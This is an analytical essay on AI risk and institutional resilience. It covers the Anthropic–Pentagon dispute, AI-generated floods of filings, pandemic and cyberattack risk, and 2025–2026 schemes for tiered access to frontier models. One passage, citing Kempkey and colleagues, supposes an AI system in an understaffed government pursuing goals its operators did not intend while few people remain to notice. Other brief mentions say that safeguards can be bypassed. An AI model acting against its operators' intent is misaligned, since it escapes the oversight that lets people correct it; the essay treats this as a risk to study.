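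Two other considerations weaken the claim. Poor governments can afford few autonomous weapons, and plotters in fragile countries already stage coups without them, as soldiers did in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger between 2020 and 2023. AI would add less to the risk there than in a country where coups are rare because the army would refuse to take part. A foreign supplier can also cut off a government that misuses its model, unless the model is open-weight and the government has downloaded a copy.

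Established democracies have more time to prepare, but they are still at risk. The finding that strong judicial constraints help democracies survive comes from a period when rulers who ignored a judge still needed people to carry out their orders. Legislatures in these countries can decide now who may command military AI and which orders it must reject. If they wait until the systems are in use, they may be asking leaders to give up a power they already have.

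### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US defence department, which the government now calls the Department of War, is an early test of whether a developer's refusal can protect people, and which people. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. The terms prohibited using Anthropic's model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to a later court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

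Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, refused on 26 February. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he points out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He wrote that the department had threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. These threats conflict, because the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

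President Trump then ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported. In early March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and officials had at most 180 days to remove it from the department's systems.

Judges have since disagreed about whether this was legal. The department had relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California found one to be "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

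Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicts that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

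Even before the dispute, the ban on surveillance covered only Americans, and Amodei wrote that the company supports using AI for "lawful foreign intelligence". American law gives foreigners much weaker protection. In 1990, for example, the Supreme Court held that the constitutional limits on searches did not apply to a Mexican suspect's homes in Mexico. The contract would not have stopped the department from using Claude to analyse bulk data about people in Kenya if American law allowed it.

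The ban on autonomous weapons did more to protect foreigners, who are the most likely targets of such weapons. But Amodei objected mainly that current models are too unreliable, and said that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical to national defence. A safeguard based on the models' unreliability will weaken as they improve. The dispute also involved only one American customer, so it does not show what Anthropic would refuse a foreign government.

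A soldier who refuses an order may persuade others to refuse, and a whole army is harder to replace than a software supplier. Amodei wrote that the department would contract only with AI companies that accept "any lawful use", so one company's refusal protects people only if its competitors refuse too.

### Floods of filings

AI can also weaken institutions when nobody intends it to. Writing an appeal or a records request takes effort, which keeps the number of submissions near what officials can read. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, argues that AI removes this limit because one person can now produce thousands of different, plausible submissions with almost no effort. The law often requires agencies to process them all.

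In the paper's best example, which did not involve AI, activists flooded local offices with requests for public records after the 2020 American election. Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents.

Agencies can use software to filter submissions, but any filter makes mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an appeals office can decide 1,000 cases a month and receives 900 genuine appeals and 9,000 fake ones generated by AI. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the fakes and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the genuine appeals lets through 450 fakes and 855 genuine appeals, so the backlog grows by 305 cases a month. A stricter filter that catches 99 per cent of the fakes but rejects 15 per cent of the genuine appeals lets through 90 fakes and 765 genuine appeals. The office can then keep up, but 135 people a month lose their appeals without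 a hearing.

Fees and complicated forms would also reduce the flood, but they would be hardest on people with the least money or time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues prefer to change how the public takes part. In a consultation, for example, people could vote on short statements instead of sending in text, or the agency could invite a randomly selected panel of citizens. Both methods require a reliable way to check that participants are real people. They also suit consultations better than appeals, since a panel cannot replace an individual's right to challenge a decision.

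An increase in filings can be a good sign. Few Australians appealed against their Robodebts, partly because they could not work out how. A chatbot that helped claimants write appeals might have overwhelmed the tribunal, but it would also have brought the legal error before many more judges. An agency that treats every increase in filings as an attack will shut out people who previously did not know how to complain.

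### Lost expertise and unexplained decisions

The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) make a much broader claim in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions". They argue that officials who hand work to AI lose the skills to do it, and that new staff no longer learn from experienced ones. Their example of a human check is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not pass it on. An automated system would have had no career to risk and no reason of its own to object.

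They also argue that an unexplained decision is arbitrary even when it is right. In one of their hypothetical cases, the tax authorities demand $100,000 because an AI system found unpaid tax, but they cannot explain how the system reached that figure. This leaves no reasoning for the taxpayer to dispute or a judge to review. Dutch parents accused of benefit fraud were in a similar position.

In a reply summarised in *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, the law scholar Andrew Perlman says that Hartzog and Silbey seem to measure AI against institutions as they ought to work, and ignore cases where AI might fix existing failings. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors review recent scholarship, praises the focus of Hartzog and Silbey's article but says that even someone unenthusiastic about AI "may find a lot to disagree with".

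The welfare cases support both sides. Australia's false debts followed the removal of staff checks, but the tribunal was already secretive before Robodebt, and officials misled the Ombudsman without the help of software. Hartzog and Silbey identify real dangers but do not show that these outweigh the benefits everywhere. Their claim that AI will destroy institutions even when people use it as its designers intended is too strong, because an agency can require reasons for every decision and keep enough staff to check them.

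### AI in place of officials in fragile states

The balance could be different where there are hardly any staff. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) considers countries weakened by long civil or regional wars. Such a government loses officials and money, so it may use AI to fill jobs in administration, intelligence and planning. The system then gains access to sensitive information and permission to act without approval. If it pursues goals its operators did not intend, few people are left who could notice or step in.

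Kempkey and colleagues also say AI might instead strengthen a fragile state by improving its records, helping its agencies coordinate and reducing corruption. They think the result will depend on whether AI mainly helps people supervise the government's work or replaces them. They consider this hopeful case even more speculative than the pessimistic one.

That ranking seems too pessimistic for routine work. Governments do not need a very capable model to keep a searchable land register or a dated record of each payment that auditors can inspect. The Brazilian audits worked because auditors could compare invoices with the roads. Using AI to replace the only official in a district who can correct a wrongful refusal is much riskier, and an understaffed ministry may struggle to tell the two uses apart when it signs a contract. A useful test is whether a named person can still overrule the system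 and has time to do so. Better records, like any gain in state capacity, could also help a government repress people.

### Pandemics and cyberattacks

Some harms reach a country however good its own institutions are. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this problem in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), using an island where each family builds the sea wall along its own land. The water comes in over the lowest stretch and floods families with higher walls too. Smallpox posed the same problem. Many rich countries had been free of it for decades, but travellers could bring it back until health workers stopped the last natural outbreak, in Somalia in 1977.

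An engineered pandemic could start wherever a group can get equipment and genetic material without anyone checking. Suppose that in each of the ten worst-protected countries there is a 0.5 per cent chance a year that someone releases such a virus, and that the chance is 0.01 per cent in each of 190 others. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one release is

1 − 0.995¹⁰ × 0.9999¹⁹⁰ ≈ 6.7 per cent

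Halving the risk in all 190 better-protected countries lowers the overall risk to about 5.8 per cent, while halving it in the ten weakest lowers the overall risk to 4.3 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why a rich country might gain more from paying for laboratory inspections abroad than from adding to its own.

The weakest point can be in a rich country. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The weakest-link problem applies mainly to prevention. Once a disease is spreading, a vaccine developed in one country can protect people everywhere, and a good health service still saves lives at home.

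Kempkey and colleagues estimate expected harm from catastrophic terrorism by multiplying the rate of attempts by their success rate and severity. If AI raised the rate of attempts and their success rate by a fifth each, expected harm would rise by 44 per cent (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). They judge it "likely or probable" (55 to 75 per cent on the British government's scale) that more small wars would increase this expected harm. That judgement covers only whether the harm would increase, not by how much.

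Their evidence includes the spread of fighting skills across borders. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and cartel members reportedly later joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn more. So far, though, people have passed on their own skills rather than AI knowledge. The evidence on biological weapons is mixed. A RAND study in January 2024 found that language models did not significantly improve plans for an attack, while another in December 2025 found that newer models could guide users through technical steps. The studies used different methods and measured different outcomes.

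A cyberattack can be over before any institution responds. In June 2017 attackers hid malicious code, later called NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Within hours it had disabled computers at Maersk, a Danish shipping company, and Merck, an American drugmaker. A White House assessment put the total damage at about $10 billion. Denmark's courts and newspapers are among the freest in the world, but they could not help Maersk during the attack. The company rebuilt its network with data from a machine in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the code reached it.

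NotPetya did not use AI, but Kempkey and colleagues point out that AI agents can now find weaknesses in software, write code to exploit them and carry out break-ins with little human help. When attacks happen that quickly, a society depends on its coping capacity, which is the resources it has, such as backups and engineers on call, to respond to a shock and recover soon afterwards. Restricting access to a powerful model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, can give engineers time to repair software before attackers have the same tool.

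If the attack comes from a war zone, nobody may be able to stop it at the source. Kempkey and colleagues warn that no government may have undisputed authority there, or be able to reach the computers safely.

### Resilience that falls as capability rises

The equation H = a + bC + cR + dCR assumed that resilience R stays the same as the AI's capability C grows. Suppose instead that each unit of capability removes a tenth of the resilience a society started with, R₀:

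R = R₀ × (1 − 0.1C)

With the invented values from earlier, b = 10 and d = −8, AI adds 10C − 8CR units of harm. The table shows the result for a society whose resilience starts at 0.9.

| Capability C | Resilience R | Harm prevented (8CR) | AI harm if R stayed at 0.9 | AI harm as R falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 15.1 | 8.4 | 14.9 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 18.0 | 14.0 | 32.0 |
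| 8 | 0.18 | 11.5 | 22.4 | 68.5 |

The amount of harm the institutions prevent rises until C reaches 5, then falls. At C = 5, a small increase in capability adds as much harm as it would in a society with no resilience, because it also weakens protection against the harm AI was already doing.

Weaker institutions also allow more harm unrelated to AI, since a court overwhelmed by AI-generated filings also hears its other cases late. With a = 100 and c = −80, as before, the fall in resilience from 0.9 to 0.81 adds 80 × 0.09 = 7.2 units of ordinary harm. One unit of capability therefore adds 3.5 + 7.2 = 10.7 units of harm in the resilient society. In a fragile society whose resilience starts at 0.1, it adds 9.3 + 0.8 = 10.1 units. The resilient society still suffers far less harm in total, about 39 units against 102, but AI now adds slightly more harm there than in the fragile society.

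This complicates the advice to score institutions before a technology arrives, because early scores don't reflect any damage that AI later does to them. In this example, a researcher who used the early scores would conclude that resilience gave no protection, when AI had reduced that resilience.

AI could also make institutions stronger. If better records raised the fragile society's resilience from 0.1 to 0.2, its total harm after one unit of capability would be 100 + 10 − 16 − 1.6 = 92.4, almost the same as the 92 it suffered before. A small improvement in weak institutions could therefore offset most of the harm AI does.

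Real institutions will decline unevenly. A coup could end judicial independence overnight, and an appeals office may cope well until the month when filings exceed what its staff can decide. National scores that experts update once a year would probably show such changes late, but the office can spot a growing backlog sooner by counting its undecided cases every week.

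## Which countries got access to the strongest models in 2025 and 2026

Developers and governments can also try to limit harm through tiered access, which gives different users, organisations or countries different levels of access to a model, or access at different times. American officials and companies did this several times between January 2025 and October 2026. They considered alliances, the risk of theft, security practices and how many people depend on a company's software. None of their published criteria mentions independent courts or a free press.

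Withholding a model from a country limits how people there can use it, including how police can use it against residents. But it does not stop people in other countries from using the model against those residents.

### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

A week before President Joe Biden left office, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It controlled exports of the advanced chips that developers need to train models. It also controlled model weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who has a model's weights can copy and run it. The law firm Gibson Dunn's guide *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes the rule's three tiers of countries.

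| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of the strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | Most of the world, including Israel, Singapore and several NATO members | Capped for each country | Only under set security conditions |
| 3 | Macau and 23 others, including China, Russia and Iran | Normally refused | Refused |

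The cap for each second-tier country was 790 million units of processing performance for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Companies in those countries could get more if they met long lists of security requirements. The controls on weights covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, except open-weight models.

To enter the top tier, a country had to have government measures that stopped advanced technology from reaching other countries, and an environment that encouraged its firms to use AI for the shared security interests of the United States and its allies. The first criterion covers a small part of state capacity, the ability to enforce export controls, and the second concerns alliance with the United States.

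The Bureau of Industry and Security said it was controlling the technology partly because AI could assist mass surveillance and other human rights violations, but it did not consider whether a country's judges could stop such surveillance. As a result, Estonia and Costa Rica were in the same tier as Uganda. Cyprus, a democracy in the European Union, was in the bottom tier with North Korea.

The 18 favoured partners all had elected governments and fairly strong courts. A researcher who later compared the harm AI did in different tiers could therefore have been misled by how countries were assigned to them.

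The rule also put no new limits on using a model over the internet. A ministry in Uganda could have sent questions to the best American model through an app, although it could not easily have obtained a copy. The tiers therefore mostly limited where companies could train and store models, and did little to stop a repressive government from using one.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before most of it was due to take effect. CEPA, a Washington think tank, links the decision to a wider effort to remove regulation and make American technology indispensable abroad.

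### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. The company gave the model to about 50 organisations instead of releasing it to the public. Through this programme, called Project Glasswing, the organisations could find and repair flaws in their own software. They included Microsoft, Apple and the bank JPMorgan Chase, according to FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos*, a guide for people who provide financial services to the poor.

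Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. The company then invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. A successful attack on the software of any of these organisations could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

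Choosing partners on that basis favours companies with a wide commercial reach. Malawi has just over 20 million people, so an attack that stopped every payment in the country would affect far fewer than 100 million. That figure described most partners and was not a fixed minimum. Repairing widely used software also protects customers in small countries. But the number of people affected doesn't measure how well they could cope. A week without electronic payments may do more damage in a country where few people have savings.

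Nationality also seems to have affected who got access at first. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) recalls foreign diplomats' frustration that the programme began with only American participants.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It belonged to the same class as Mythos but had stronger safeguards and was meant for general use. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut down both models for everyone.

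According to CEPA, Amazon had reportedly raised concerns about cybersecurity. The government believed that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the demonstration the company reviewed revealed only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. The company had an interest in playing down the problem. But it also conceded that no developer could make safeguards perfect, and accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

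*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, kept access to the older Mythos Preview after the shutdown, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access. Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU only days before the order, after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

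On 26 June Lutnick exempted "trusted partners", all of them American organisations, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that the group excluded foreign organisations. OpenAI's restriction suggests that the government had concerns beyond its dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, although that dispute may have influenced how it treated Anthropic.

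The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed.

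### Why lawyers disputed the order

Export controls usually apply when someone sends an item abroad, such as a chip or a technical file. Anthropic's foreign customers sent questions over the internet and got answers back, while the model's weights stayed on the company's servers. The Commerce Department therefore had to treat the model as a controlled item and answering a foreigner's question as exporting it.

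*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the order, one of which is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, but the order did not identify that item. The department had also never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

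The second ground was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern a factual basis. But the order applied to all foreigners, including hospitals in Canada, and the firm found no precedent for using the regulation that broadly.

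The department had also weakened its own case by telling companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department did not yet have that power.

The government's position makes some practical sense. An attacker can ask a model for working exploit code without having its weights, so a rule that covers only weights misses much of the danger. That is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but weaker evidence that existing law already allowed the order.

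Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. An agreement between Anthropic and the government, rather than a court ruling, restored access. American institutions gave the company and its customers ways to challenge the decision. EU institutions had no comparable way to restore ENISA's access, however independent EU judges were.

### "Trusted partners" at the G7 and in Washington

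While the order was in force, Lutnick proposed at the G7 summit in France that "trusted partners" should get privileged access to the latest American models. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* explains that broader access would let members build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China. The summit reached no firm conclusion, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. CEPA warned that access would become a privilege Washington could grant or withdraw at will.

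In July the White House launched a programme called Gold Eagle to work with companies to find and fix software flaws. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites anonymous sources who said developers would now need explicit approval for each partner. A White House official denied this and said companies alone decide when and to whom they release models.

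Axios' *Scoop* describes the review framework that officials showed to companies in August. The framework builds on a 2 June executive order that invited developers to give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before release. It covers only closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Axios could not establish who the trusted partners would be or whether foreign governments could qualify, and the White House did not plan to publish the framework. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that companies were no better informed in September.

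Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. The institute, a government body, had evaluated Mythos and helped to test Fable's safeguards. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to secure American systems first. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quotes another reason the White House gave: "Because they're American companies". President Trump said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Anthropic then restricted the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

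*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the White House reversed its decision in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Britain's courts, newspapers and civil service were the same in October as in September, so they cannot be the reason Britain lost access or regained it.

After these decisions, the American government saw new closed models first, and Britain had early access that depended on American consent. Other governments had no published way to qualify for early access. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply chains exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*. The accord is another sign that access to American technology increasingly depends on a country's position towards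 China.

### China's draft export controls

China's commerce ministry proposed its own controls on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft therefore resembles the AI Diffusion Rule more than the American order of June 2026.

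Technology that developers have already made public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The reported terms depend on the kind of technology and how it leaves China, and do not mention the receiving country's courts or press.

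### What decided access

The last column of the table shows whether the strength of a recipient's courts, press or civil service was part of the stated ground.

| Decision | Who decided | Who got access | Stated ground | Courts, press or civil service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | US Commerce Department | 18 partners almost freely, most others with limits | Preventing diversion, shared security interests | Only officials' ability to control exports |
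| Project Glasswing, April 2026 | Anthropic | About 50 organisations | Securing important software | No |
| Glasswing expansion, 2 June | Anthropic | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Damage an attack could do, security practice | No |
| Export order, 12 June | US Commerce Department | US nationals on paper, nobody in practice | National security | No |
| Exemptions, 26 June | US Commerce Department | Selected US organisations | Defending critical infrastructure | No |
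| Lifting, 30 June | US Commerce Department | Fable users worldwide, Mythos partners | Anthropic's security commitments | No |
| G7 proposal, June | US commerce secretary | "Trusted partners", with no agreed list | Alliance, cyber defence | No |
| Review framework, August | White House | US government first, then trusted partners | National security, criteria unpublished | Unknown |
| British testers, September to October | White House | Excluded, then readmitted | American review first | No |
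| Draft controls, October | China's commerce ministry | Foreign users online, licensed exporters | Includes preventing misuse | None reported |

No scheme openly used institutional resilience to decide who got access, although some researchers have proposed grading access by it. The unpublished August framework might contain such a test, but there is no sign of one in the reporting. The other decisions depended on different combinations of alliance, nationality, security practice and commercial reach.

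The decision-makers' aims help explain this. American officials were mainly trying to keep rivals from stealing a model or using it to attack the United States. Anthropic wanted to fix the software whose failure would hurt the most people. Neither aim requires knowing whether a foreign government would use the model against its own critics. A country can secure its data centres against theft and still have no judge who could stop its police from misusing the models inside them.

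A free press mattered in the country that made most of the decisions. Much of what the public knows about Gold Eagle, the August framework and the request to withhold models from Britain comes from officials and other insiders who spoke to reporters anonymously. Without them, a foreign government might not have learned that the framework existed.

### The case for giving defenders a head start

In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. It argued that defenders should use that time to fix their software. Releasing Mythos to everyone would have immediately given attackers the same tool, and the company said no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent this. A filter that blocks every request to find flaws would also block engineers who want to fix them.

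The argument is sound if defenders can act before others catch up, but they may not have long. On 17 July, just over three months after Mythos was announced, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. CNBC reports that it largely matched Fable and GPT-5.6 and beat them on at least one benchmark. The comparison concerns general ability, and RUSI thinks closed models were still better at the hardest kinds of hacking. Even so, nobody designing an access scheme could count on a lead of several years.

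The number of partners is also small compared with the need. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if only 100,000 needed them, the first 200 partners would be 0.2 per cent of that number. Anthropic says many of its partners maintain software that others rely on, so one repair can protect thousands of organisations. It also planned to admit more organisations abroad, and it sells a security product based on its public models.

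### Banks and public services without access

How much the excluded countries lose depends on who wrote the flawed software and whether anyone can repair it. A small bank in Malawi benefits when a Glasswing partner fixes an operating system that the bank also uses. But the bank must still install the update, and it gets no help with code that a local contractor wrote for it years ago. The update can also increase the risk for those who install it late, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

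In this invented example, a bank has 100 serious software flaws, 60 in widely used software and 40 in its own code. Glasswing partners find and fix 80 per cent of the 60, or 48. If the bank had Mythos, it could also find 80 per cent of the 40, or 32. A bank with enough engineers installs every update and repairs every flaw it finds, while an understaffed one manages half of each. The table shows how many flaws remain.

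| | Without access to Mythos | With access to Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Too few engineers | 76 | 60 |
| Enough engineers | 52 | 20 |

Access to the model removes 32 flaws in the well-staffed bank but only 16 in the understaffed one. In this example, hiring engineers would help the excluded bank more than access would, and doing both would help most. Anthropic says that finding flaws is no longer the main difficulty. Its partners now struggle to verify, report and repair them all.

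Poorer countries are more likely to be short of such engineers. FinDev Gateway cites an International Monetary Fund finding that financial-sector cybersecurity rules in emerging and developing economies are often inadequate. The guide adds that it is unclear how far the protections developed under Glasswing will reach microfinance lenders, mobile money services and community banks. Many of them lack the resources to build such defences alone.

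The guide's best example is an attack in July 2024 on one technology company that served small banks in rural India. Nearly 300 institutions lost their payment systems, and customers could not withdraw cash or pay digitally, although nobody reported financial losses. The attack shows that many poor customers can depend on one supplier. Giving that supplier access to a better tool, and helping it make repairs, might protect all of those institutions without giving each one access separately. The attack happened almost two years before Mythos, so it is not evidence that exclusion caused harm.

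Nobody has yet measured how many attacks the restrictions on Mythos caused or prevented. Attackers may not need a model like Mythos. RUSI warns that attention to frontier models can distract from basic weaknesses, such as poor login controls and staff who fall for phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords). A hospital with those weaknesses would gain more from fixing them than from joining Glasswing.

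### Replies from excluded governments and researchers

European officials objected more to another country's power to change the limits without warning than to the limits themselves. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, said that Europe could not build on "access that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government". Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the European Commission still wanted access to Mythos through Glasswing and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked that partners help set the standards rather than have them imposed from outside.

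RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access but asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and how those left out can appeal. It contrasts the classified American threshold with the EU's AI Act, a public law that lets the EU's AI Office require access to a model to evaluate it. RUSI notes, however, that developers are reluctant to open their models to a regulator. Chatham House adds that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence that all governments, including the American one, need in a shared crisis.

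Excluded countries can also build their own AI or use open-weight models from China. Kerry counts 135 government-funded projects in some 46 countries that aim to build "sovereign" (nationally controlled) AI. RUSI reports that Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen models, and that Huawei markets the Chinese model DeepSeek in Africa and Latin America. Open-weight models protect a country from a sudden cut-off, even if its government uses them to track its opponents.

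*Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) raises a longer-term worry that unequal access will widen the differences between countries' institutions. In this account, governments that work with advanced AI will learn how to regulate it and set up the offices to do so, while governments without access fall behind. The paper's historical analogy is the Black Death, after which serfdom weakened in western Europe and grew stronger in the east. The analogy cannot show that AI will have a similar effect, and some governments without early access may learn from others' mistakes. If the paper is right, though, exclusion would reduce adaptive capacity, a society's ability to change its rules and systems over years so that later shocks do less harm. Officials who have never tested a strong model would find it harder to recognise an attack that uses one, or to judge a supplier's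 claims about its safeguards.

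## Proposals to match access to a society's resilience

Some researchers propose that access schemes take account of a society's resilience, but none openly did so in 2025 or 2026. Such a scheme would need a way to estimate how well a society would withstand a given capability, and a rule for deciding access based on that estimate.

### Adapting to capabilities that have already spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces the harm AI does through five steps: a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Governments and companies can intervene before any of these steps. They can change what developers build or who gets it, or they can adapt, which means reducing the damage from a capability without changing its development or spread. In the equation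 for harm, limits on access lower C, while adaptation lowers the harm that a given C does.

Adaptation can take the form of avoidance, defence or remedy. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving away secrets. The company can avoid some attacks by keeping staff contact details private, and defend itself by training staff and letting very few of them open sensitive files. As a remedy, it can plant false documents among the real ones, so that stolen files are worth less to a foreign buyer. Courts can discourage misuse through a credible threat of punishment, and can repair some of the damage by ordering a new election, as in Malawi.

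Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons not to rely on access limits alone. Training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. People can also remove or bypass a model's safeguards, and access limits block good uses along with bad ones.

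Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. This adaptive capacity is narrower than institutional resilience, which also includes repairing harm without changing any rules, as when a judge frees a wrongly arrested man. The framework is useful for generating ideas, but they make no claim about how well particular measures work or which countries could carry them out.

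### Scoring a country's readiness

Gandhi and colleagues proposed the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework to fill part of that gap. It sorts indicators into vulnerability (background conditions that make harm more likely or more severe), coping capacity and adaptive capacity. The table gives examples for the two kinds of risk they have worked on so far.

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
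|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services, number and severity of past attacks | Hospital beds, population health, presence of extremist groups |
| Coping capacity | Incident response teams, security professionals, speed of installing updates | Emergency plans, medical stockpiles, trained medics |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists, security standards for infrastructure | Screening of DNA orders, long-term health planning |

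The list includes wealth, state capacity and democracy as indicators of vulnerability to both risks, but it has no separate indicator for courts or newspapers. It therefore measures readiness for attacks much better than protection against a government that misuses AI.

Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia but did not attempt an overall score. They had not defined an ideal level of resilience or collected data on other countries, so they could not say whether Australia's figures were good enough. For example, Australia has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but that comparison does not show how many beds an engineered epidemic would need.

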